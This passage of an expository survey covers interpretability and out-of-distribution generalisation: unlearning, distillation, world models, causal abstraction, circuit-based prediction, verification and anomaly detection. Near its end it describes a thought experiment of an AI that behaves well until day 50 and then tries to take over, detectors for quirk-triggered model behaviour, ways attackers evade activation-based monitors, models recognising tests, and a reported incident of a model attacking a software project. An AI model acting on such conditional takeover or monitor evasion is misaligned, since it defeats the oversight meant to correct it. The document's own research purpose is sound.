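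Lee and colleagues found this difference by training the models further and measuring how fast they learned, which did not require looking inside them. A defender of role descriptions could therefore count a model's response to training as part of its behaviour, much as Sternberg counted response time. But tests of the unchanged models would not have revealed the difference, and an evaluator who has access only to a model's answers cannot train the model further.

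The difference matters to anyone who releases a model that others can fine-tune. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back what a model had unlearned. To counter relearning, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then train it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the damage. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the material did, using 60–80% of the compute.

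*DETER* (2026) compares several methods and finds that leaving material out of a model's original training gives longer-lasting protection than unlearning it afterwards. Actively suppressing the knowledge during that training made it even harder for an attacker to teach the model.

### Students that copy a teacher by other means

In *distillation*, developers train a smaller model to match a larger one's outputs. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019, with DistilGPT2, its 6-layer distilled version. They looked for the parts each model uses to continue a series of numbers. They tested each part by replacing its activity with an average taken from scrambled series and measuring how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one shrank.

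Both models have an attention head that picks out the numbers, but disabling it reduced GPT-2's lead by 33% and DistilGPT2's by 88%. Disabling the head that helps work out the next number reduced their leads by 35% and 78%, respectively. DistilGPT2, the student, also combines the work of two of its teacher's layers into one and lacks the teacher's head for detecting repeated items. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer parts and lacks the teacher's backups.

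DistilGPT2 is more fragile partly because it is smaller. It has 72 attention heads to GPT-2's 144, so disabling one removes twice as large a share of them. The two models' outputs also match only roughly: the right answer leads by an average of 6.12 in the teacher and 3.75 in the student. Still, the students were also more fragile in two other pairs, including a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a distilled version with about half as many. A developer who plans to compress a distilled model further should not assume it will tolerate the same changes as its teacher.

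### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without having learned the rules that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits that follow Newton's laws. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet instead.

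Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is proportional to their product and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A model that had organised its predictions around this law should need few examples to predict the forces correctly. This model predicted them poorly, and when the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and different ones for different parts of the data.

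Their general test works the same way. They fine-tune a model many times on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the world. Two inputs that describe the same state should then get the same answer, and two that describe different states should usually get different answers. In the board game Othello, the models they tested tended to treat different positions alike if the positions had the same legal next moves.

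Kepler described planets' paths as ellipses before Newton was born, so accurate orbit prediction does not require Newton's law. The transformer could therefore still have learned a good but narrower account of orbits, despite its failure. A network may also contain useful information about forces that a short round of fine-tuning does not use. Vafa and colleagues deliberately test how a model adapts to new tasks, rather than what one can read from its internals, because users will depend on how it adapts.

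### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

An earlier study supports a similar point about maps, but it changed the route instead of the weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

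Legal moves are weak evidence that a program has an accurate internal model of a game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that always picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because a column is seldom full.

The researchers therefore tested whether each model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The true map scores 1 on this test. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

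The shortest-route model normally produced valid routes 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when the researchers added detours by replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The wandering model did much better, with 97% of its routes still valid when half the turns were detours, and 74% when three-quarters were.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had incoherent maps. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examine the wandering model's internals and dispute this conclusion for that model. They identified a pattern of activity for nearly every intersection, and for 99.4% of intersections this pattern correctly indicated all the legal moves. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the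 five that grew most in 93.3%.

By their account, the model represents the street map well but sometimes loses track of its current location. The patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activity, an example of superposition. Training included very few long trips that were still far from their destination. On such trips, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can dominate. The model then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal at the current one. Strengthening the signal for the current intersection or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

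Beckmann and colleagues also question the test that compares two routes to the same intersection. When they moved the destination farther away, the model's score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although its internal activity still indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. A low score can therefore result from a difficult remaining route as well as from a poor map. They analyzed failures only in the wandering model, so it is unclear whether the shortest-route model, which did badly with a few detours, has a poor map or loses track of its position on a good one.

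## Whether structural descriptions predict behaviour on new inputs

Beckmann and colleagues could explain the taxi model's illegal turns because they examined its internal activity. The natural response to the failures so far is to examine every system this way and describe its mechanism instead of its role. This has worked in several cases. Gravity does not appear in the formula for a balance wheel's period, so a chronometer should keep time in Cayenne. The procedure inside the network that learned addition modulo 113 gives the right sum for every pair, and the CompCert compiler's correctness proof covers programs that nobody has run.

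But people designed the chronometer and the compiler, and the addition network is tiny. Researchers studying a large trained network have to infer its mechanism from experiments, so they need a standard for judging whether the inference is correct.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

One such standard is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a general theory of it in *Causal Abstraction*. Roughly, a simple algorithm faithfully summarises a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

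Their main example is a task with four inputs, a, b, c and d. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for this has three variables besides the inputs:

Y₁ = (a equals b)

Y₂ = (c equals d)

Z = (Y₁ equals Y₂)

For the input 4, 4, 7, 2, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer Z is false. Keeping this input but setting Y₂ to true, its value for the input 1, 3, 5, 5, makes Z true.

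To test whether a network works this way, researchers guess which of its units hold Y₂. They run the network on 1, 3, 5, 5, record the activity of those units, and paste it into a run on 4, 4, 7, 2. If the guess is right, the network's answer should change from false to true. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

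If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score is just ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Causal abstraction is therefore a kind of behavioural equivalence whose tests also include changes inside the system. A network that had memorised every answer would do well on ordinary tests but probably fail the swaps, because none of its units would hold Y₂. But researchers still choose which inputs and swaps to try, and a good score on those may not extend to others.

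### Several algorithms for one network

Several different descriptions of a network can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible *circuit*, meaning a subset of its units and connections that leads from input to output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

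The researchers also started with two algorithms and looked for them in the network. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks for (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately and answers 1 if it finds either. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' variables to units that achieved this.

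The figure of 85 may exaggerate the disagreement, since some of the circuits could differ only in which redundant connections they include. Having several correct descriptions is also harmless if they all make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop looking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict behaviour or help people control it. But two descriptions with perfect scores may disagree about an input or a change that nobody has tried, and their scores are no basis for choosing between them.

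Many more algorithms can match a network if researchers allow complicated ways of matching them. A variable in the algorithm may be spread over many units, so researchers usually apply a mathematical map to the network's activity before swapping any values. Most use linear maps, which only rotate, stretch or mix the units' values. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

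One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activity in the network. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activity, carry out the algorithm, and convert the result into activity that leads to the desired output. The researchers then attribute to the network an algorithm that the map carries out.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With non-linear maps, an algorithm for the task matched the untrained models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though these models could not do the task. A description can therefore get a perfect score and still be useless for predicting what a model will do in normal operation.

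Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but it requires assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. The map's complexity is therefore some evidence of what a network has learned, but the researchers see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

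### Adding one more input

A description can also pass every intervention on one set of inputs and fail as soon as the set grows. Imagine a device on a wall with two thermometers that always agree. The first sends its reading to a memory cell, which sends it on to a display. The second has no connection to anything. Someone then describes the device, wrongly, with a chain of three variables:

second thermometer → memory cell → display

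When both thermometers read 0 or both read 1, this description correctly predicts the memory cell and the display. It also correctly predicts the results of the interventions. For example, if an experimenter forces the memory cell to hold 1 while both thermometers read 0, the display shows 1, as predicted. But when the first thermometer reads 1 and the second reads 0, the display shows 1, although the description predicts 0.

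Adding the condition that the thermometers' readings are equal would make the description's predictions correct. But the description would still be wrong about the cause, and a technician who relied on it would replace the wrong thermometer. An experimenter could find the error by changing only one thermometer's reading, but that is a new input, and an ordinary test of the outputs on it would find the error too.

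Accurate simplifications have limits of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

½ [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)],

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For 5 and 3 this gives ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5. They simplify the network in steps until only a short algorithm remains, which checks which number is larger and outputs it. One step replaces ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ + x₂, which makes no difference as long as both numbers are positive.

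The algorithm and the network give different outputs for negative numbers. Given −3 and −1, the algorithm outputs −1, but the network outputs ½(0 + 2 + 0) = 1. The simplification removed a detail that matters for these inputs. Anyone who had kept the full formula could have predicted the mistake without running the network. Structural descriptions can therefore predict behaviour on new inputs if they keep the details that affect the output on those inputs. In a network with billions of weights, it is hard to know in advance which details those are.

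### Interventions that create unnatural activity

Experiments meant to find a mechanism can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two units' natural values, plotted as points, fill a circle of radius r around zero. Combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is at least 41% farther from the centre than any natural point. The paper proves that some swap of this kind leaves the natural region unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the units.

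Pushing a network's activity outside the range that natural inputs produce is often harmless, because later layers may not be affected by the difference, but it can also make a wrong theory of the network look correct. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. An experimenter who wants to change the answer from B to A might take the average difference between the network's activity on A's and on B's, and add it to the activity on a B. For one of the two kinds of B, this works only because it switches on the third unit. The experiment seems to confirm a theory of how the network recognises A's, although the network never recognises a natural A in this way.

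The researchers found unnatural activity with three widely used methods, including one that searches for the linear maps used in causal abstraction. They then added a penalty for unnatural activity to that method. On a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the activity more natural without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues also tested whether the maps they had found still worked on categories left out of the search. The more unnatural the activity during the search, the worse the maps did on the new categories, and the degree of unnaturalness accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Researchers can therefore treat unnatural activity as a warning, but Grant and colleagues have no reliable method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

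### Using circuits to predict accuracy

These difficulties show that a structural description can be wrong or too narrow, but they leave open whether structural evidence predicts behaviour better than ordinary test scores do. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* ("OOD" means "out of distribution").

For each category, such as dogs, they extract the circuit that mainly produces that answer on photographs and the circuit that produces it on, say, paintings. They then measure how similar the circuits are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's score is

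average similarity between circuits for the same category − average similarity between circuits for different categories.

If a network's circuits for the same animal in different styles have an average similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for different animals have an average similarity of 0.3, the network scores 0.5. A network scores low if it recognises dogs differently in each style, or if its circuits for dogs and horses are nearly the same.

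The researchers applied this to 48 image classifiers, one for each combination of four network designs, four training methods and three ways of discouraging overfitting. The images came from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each classifier was trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. The circuit score used only the training styles.

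The classifiers' ranking by circuit score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the new style. For ordinary accuracy, measured on held-out images from the training styles, the correlation was 0.73. The agreement method of Baek and colleagues reached 0.72, even though it also uses unlabelled images in the new style. CKA, a common measure that compares networks' activity rather than their circuits, reached 0.58. On two larger collections, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score, and 0.68 and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy.

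This is good evidence that structure adds information, at least for ranking image classifiers, but the practical gain may be smaller than the correlations suggest. When the new style was cartoons, the top five classifiers by circuit score included all the best ones. An engineer ranking by ordinary accuracy would have had to try the top seven to find them all.

The method also needs varied training data. When Banerjee and colleagues used only one training style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, because there was nothing to compare. They prove that the score will rank classifiers correctly given enough styles, but the proof assumes that classifiers with higher accuracy on new styles also have higher circuit scores. That assumption is the main point at issue, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so they did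 not test whether the score could separate networks that differed only in chance details of training, like the 100 copies of BERT.

### Whether two models work in the same way

If two models share a mechanism, a researcher could study one and apply the findings to the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without first identifying it. It defines two models as *interpretively equivalent* if any network that implements the algorithm of one also implements the algorithm of the other.

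The researchers first alter parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, producing variants that should use the same algorithm as the original. They then compare the models' internal activity. If the two models use different algorithms, model 1 should resemble its own variants more than it resembles model 2. If they share an algorithm, model 1 should be closer to its variant than to model 2 only about half the time. The resulting score, *congruity*, runs from 0, when each model is always closer to its own variants, to 1, when there is no such tendency.

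To check the test on networks whose algorithms were known, the researchers wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all with at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The test could therefore distinguish mechanisms that task accuracy would hardly have separated.

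They then tested real language models on the task with John and Mary. Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models solve it with one circuit and the Pythia models with another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, so a researcher might study the small one to understand the large one. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. The result covers only one task and 200 sentences, so the two Pythia models may still differ on other text.

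Some researchers hypothesise that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, because they all learn from data about the same world. If so, findings about one model would carry over to others more often. GPT-2 and Pythia do the same task in different ways, but they are small, old models, and the hypothesis mainly concerns more capable ones.

The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method is *model stitching*, in which they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained connection. If the combined network works well, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this doesn't follow. They successfully stitched together image classifiers with very different biases, and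 even models trained for different tasks on different kinds of data. Clustered random noise also worked in place of the early layers.

A likely reason is that the connection only has to map each cluster to activations that the later layers assign to the right category. For example, one network might sort stars from moons by shape and another by position. As long as stars stay in their usual corners, a simple connection can map one network's representation of a star to the other's. The two networks will still classify a star differently when it appears in a new corner. Like the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues, a stitch can create a match that isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

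### When the structure itself changes

A correct structural description can also go out of date, because it describes a system running on a particular *substrate*, meaning its network design, software and hardware. Suppose researchers have found a pattern of activity that reveals when a language model is making a plan. If developers then give the model a file for notes, part of the planning may move into the file, where a detector built for the model's activity won't find it. A new network design can cause more trouble. Researchers had to adapt their tools for transformers before using them on Mamba, an alternative design, even though its calculations are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention. If AI systems eventually redesign themselves, they may change faster than researchers can adapt their tools.

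This is a strong objection to relying on a description after the system has changed. It is a weaker objection to studying structure at all, because even partial knowledge of a system's structure can rule out many possibilities. For example, the thermometer functions have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 + c and w₂ = −c. Their output at (1, 0) is 1 + c, which could be any number if they have been tested only on equal readings. If an engineer learns only that neither weight is larger than 2 in size, c must lie between −2 and 1, and the output between −1 and 2. If the engineer learns that the second thermometer has no effect on the output, c is 0 and the output is exactly 1.

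The engineer has to check the weights again after each retraining. But developers usually know when they have retrained a model or given it new tools, whereas the inputs can shift without anyone noticing.

Researchers disagree about how complete this knowledge can become for large models. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, is optimistic. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a unit's activity) had one main function. thezvi considers this work important but doubts that it means researchers will soon understand such models fully.

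The estimate may also depend on the text that the researchers used. Some induction heads, for example, only copy on random text but do something more complex on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts Goodfire examined and proposes repeating the work on gibberish, on jailbreaks, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation of a unit should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

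### A change of priorities in the laboratories

Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for more practical problems during 2025. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, which Lindsey announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. It now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

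Models' outputs and written reasoning may be becoming less useful for detecting problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, where it matters how the model interpreted its situation when it acted.

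The team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models in operation, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor can be useful without a full description of the model, as long as the activity it detects reliably accompanies misconduct. Anthropic can measure this for known kinds of misconduct, but a new kind might produce different activity.

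## Safety claims that rest on role descriptions

A company that calls its model honest usually means that the model gave honest answers in the company's tests. If nothing else supports the claim, it is a *role-level safety claim*, one that rests only on a description of what the system does and on tests of its behaviour. The argument against relying on such claims has four premises and a conclusion:

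1. The evidence for the claim is the model's behaviour under test conditions.
2. Several different implementations would produce that behaviour.
3. Some of them would behave differently, in ways that matter, under conditions that will occur in use.
4. The evidence does not show which implementation the model has.
5. Therefore the evidence does not support the claim for use outside the tests.

### The premises one by one

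The first premise only restricts the argument to claims that have no support beyond a role description. Developers may object to it because they also have the training data, the weights and often the model's written reasoning, but a claim that draws on these is not a role-level claim.

The second premise is hard to deny, since one can always construct another function that passes a finite set of tests. Critics reply that ordinary training is unlikely to produce most such functions and would never produce quus. Results from image classifiers often support them, since the classifiers' accuracy after many shifts falls on a line. But ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make the BERT copies diverge, and standard safety training improved MacDiarmid and colleagues' model only in chats. The probability of divergence depends on the property and the shift.

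Suppose a model is either honest everywhere (60% likely), honest only in situations like the tests (10%), or often dishonest (30%). An often dishonest model would almost certainly fail somewhere in a long series of tests, so if the model passes them all, the chance that it is honest everywhere rises to 60/70, or 86%. The tests therefore do support the claim for use elsewhere, and the conclusion as stated is too strong. But the odds between the two remaining possibilities are still 6 to 1, and a million more tests of the same kind would not change them. Someone who had given "honest only in situations like the tests" a probability of 0.1% would end up more than 99% confident that the model is honest everywhere. These tests cannot settle a disagreement about the starting odds.

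One objection to the third premise is that developers can widen their tests until real use holds few surprises. This often works for variations that testers think of and can reproduce, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels. But next year's inputs are harder to reproduce, and an attacker can choose an input after seeing which ones the developers tested. Widening may also fail if the model can recognise tests, as the newer Claude models sometimes did, because it may recognise the new ones too.

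Knowing how a model was trained helps in assessing the fourth premise. For example, a developer who knows that the coin never moved in training knows which two cues always appeared together, and can test that pair first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope that researchers will one day use such knowledge to predict what a model has learned, but they think this is a long way off. Most alignment methods shape a model through its training data, and nobody understands well how those data change its internals. People can easily undo safety fine-tuning, which suggests that it makes only shallow changes. A model might therefore keep its skills but lose its good conduct when conditions differ from those in training. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model's actions help determine which data it learns from.

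Induction from tested cases to untested ones depends on reasons for thinking that the new cases resemble the old ones. Engineers who trust a new bridge know how steel behaves under load, and doctors do not assume that a drug tested on adults is safe for infants. The argument applies the same standard to AI, so it does not undermine induction in general, although it might seem to prove too much, as Glukhov's did.

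### Whether testing is enough, and whether understanding is possible

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer people who think developers need no theory of what happens inside a model. As the paper presents this view, machine learning reached its current abilities with almost no understanding of how structure relates to generalisation, so the practical methods that have aligned models so far may keep working. Engineers also built the first steam engines by trial and error, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safety came to require thermodynamics.

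The boiler analogy is weaker than it looks, because much of boiler safety was empirical. Denis Papin's safety valve dates from around 1680, long before thermodynamics, and anyone can test a boiler by filling it with water at high pressure. Still, the people who fitted valves knew that too much pressure was the danger, while someone who wants a similar safeguard for a language model often does not know which quantity to limit.

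Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that others doubt anyone can gain the understanding they want. They cite Hendrycks and Yampolskiy for the view that the relation between data, structure and generalisation may be intractable, in which case effort would be better spent on safeguards around deployed models and on policy. They reply that researchers have already found a good deal of interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models may be easier to interpret if these converge on simpler structures. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about learning what happens inside stars that no telescope can see into. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

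The argument about role-level claims holds even if the alternative is too difficult, because that difficulty does not make a test result better evidence. It would be a reason to use models more cautiously or to accept a risk openly.

The argument supports only a weaker conclusion than the one in its fifth line. Good behaviour in tests supports a safety claim about other conditions only to the extent that there is separate reason to believe either that those conditions resemble the tests or that the model is unlikely to have an implementation that would fail in them. Developers can supply such reasons in several ways.

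### Stating a domain and declining to answer outside it

The easiest thing to add to a safety claim is where it applies. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they meet their legal duties, calls for evaluations with "external validity", meaning that their results can be used as a proxy for behaviour outside the evaluation. A company can show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use.

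If a furniture shop uses a model only to answer customers' questions about orders, the shop can sample real questions and use the rule of three to bound the model's failure rate. But stating what a model is for doesn't protect anyone unless something also blocks other inputs, and people can type anything into a general chatbot.

A system could check for itself whether it is still in its domain. *Testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning) formalizes this idea. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a finer-grained version called PQ learning.

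A TDS learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the place of use. It either rejects the new examples as a whole or accepts them and supplies a classifier h. Let f be the correct rule. With high probability, the learner has to meet two conditions:

- if it accepts, Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for inputs x from the new distribution;
- if the new distribution is the same as the old one, it accepts.

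Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by rejecting everything.

Along with h, a PQ learner supplies a selector g that accepts or rejects each input, and h answers only the accepted ones. On the new distribution, the probability that g accepts an input and h answers it wrongly must be at most ε. On the training distribution, g may reject at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Suppose the correct rule for the fire alarm that rings at 30 degrees is one of the thermometer functions f_c. If the readings are 40 and 0, the function with c = 0 gives 40, so the alarm should ring, but the function with c = −1 gives 0, so it should stay silent. Training data in which the readings always matched is consistent with both functions. If readings like 40 and 0 are common in use, a PQ learner has to decline nearly all of them, because any answer would be wrong under one of the rules.

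Klivans and colleagues prove that an efficient TDS learner can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner answers on every input. If the TDS learner rejects after seeing m examples, its decision distinguishes the new inputs from the old, which yields a test on a single input that beats chance by roughly 1/m. Applying the TDS learner again to smaller and smaller parts of the input space strengthens this test, until the space is divided into regions where the learner accepts, regions of almost only new inputs, and regions of almost only old ones. The PQ learner declines to answer in the regions of new inputs.

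The new equivalence also implies that TDS learning is hard for *halfspaces*, classifiers that divide the input space with a flat boundary, because PQ learning was already known to be hard for them. An efficient method that worked for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical rules. Efficient methods do exist when the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve. Klivans and colleagues also avoided the difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the new data.

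These guarantees all assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class and stays the same after the shift. Nobody can describe "honest answers to any question" as such a class, so the guarantees do not yet cover claims about a chatbot's honesty.

Companies that use simpler predictive models often just monitor the models' inputs for changes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that detecting a change does not show how it affects the model. One of their examples is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a database error has replaced some customers' activity with zeros, even though the customers themselves have not changed.

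The researchers simulated both cases and used two standard methods to estimate the model's new F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The method that assumes a change in the customers was off by 0.01 when the customers had changed and by 0.16 when the cause was a database error. The method that assumes an error in the records was off by 0.41 when the customers had changed and by 0.05 when the cause was a database error. Assuming that the score had stayed the same gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 respectively, so using the wrong method was worse than ignoring the shift. Engineers can use a shift detector to learn when their old evidence may no longer apply, but they need to know the cause of the shift to judge how much of that evidence is still valid.

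### Proving that two networks agree

A company that replaces a network with a compressed version may be able to prove that the two agree. *MUC-G4* (2025), which deals with compressed networks, defines the verification of a network f as deciding whether

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

P describes a region of inputs, and Q describes a property their outputs should have. If the statement is false, some input in the region is a counterexample because its output lacks the property. We can compare f with a second network g by giving both the same x and having Q require that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε.

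The thermometer functions f₀ and f₅₀, for example, differ by exactly 50 × |x₁ − x₂|, so they agree to within 0.05 whenever the two readings are at most 0.001 apart. Unlike random tests, this bound covers every input in that region, including any that an attacker picks.

The computation needed for verification rises quickly with network size. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 60 of them can be in up to 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) cites a proof that a basic verification problem is NP-complete "even for the simplest neural networks", which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

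Faster methods are less precise. *Interval propagation* calculates a range for each unit's value, layer by layer. It can fail to prove that a network matches an identical copy, because if two outputs both lie between 0 and 1, the ranges show only that they differ by at most 1. *SimCert* (2026) issues only probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out that verifying one compressed network does not cover other ways of compressing the original, so a company would need a new proof for each version it releases.

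Even a network with a proof can fail, because a proof about exact numbers ignores rounding errors. The work on quantised settings also cites research that exploits verified networks through these errors. Language models are harder still to verify, partly because of their size and partly because P has to be a formal condition on the input. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for "a message from a distressed teenager".

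If a proof shows that a new network agrees with an old one over a region of inputs, everything known about the old network's outputs in that region also holds for the new one. The new network has the same faults there too, so within that region it is exactly as safe as the old one was.

### Watching for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to identify when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal. Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center explained the idea in a 2023 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP.

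In one thought experiment, an AI checks the date every day. It behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over from day 50 onward. If training covers only the first 40 days, the AI passes every behavioural test. But a full explanation of its good behaviour would have to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds. A detector that had stored the explanation could raise the alarm without having to predict what the AI would do.

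The year may also have been constant in training, so a new year could set off the same alarm for no good reason. Xu thinks false alarms are manageable as long as inputs come from one distribution. If something has not happened in a million samples, it probably happens less than about once in a million, so a detector that flags everything new will rarely raise a false alarm. This reasoning fails after the distribution shifts, because many harmless things are new. Filan doubted that one can draw the line between normal and abnormal reasoning in the right place. An AI that faces its first military coup has to think about new problems, and a description of its reasoning loose enough to count this as normal might also allow waiting for a chance to take over.

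Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many anomaly detectors on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They gave the detectors easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions.

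The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random Bob-like case as stranger than a random Alice-like one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best kind of detector averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama one, even though it also had access to the unlabelled test questions. On subjects other than arithmetic, many scores for Llama were close to 0.5. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was usually easier when there was only one name of each kind, apparently because the detectors relied on the name itself.

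Attackers can also evade detectors that read a model's activity by crafting inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the activity looks normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they record the loss on a new input, treating the original model's own answer as correct, and the loss on a set of trusted examples. If the two losses rise and fall together across the copies, the new input probably depends on the same machinery as the trusted examples. Otherwise, the detector flags it.

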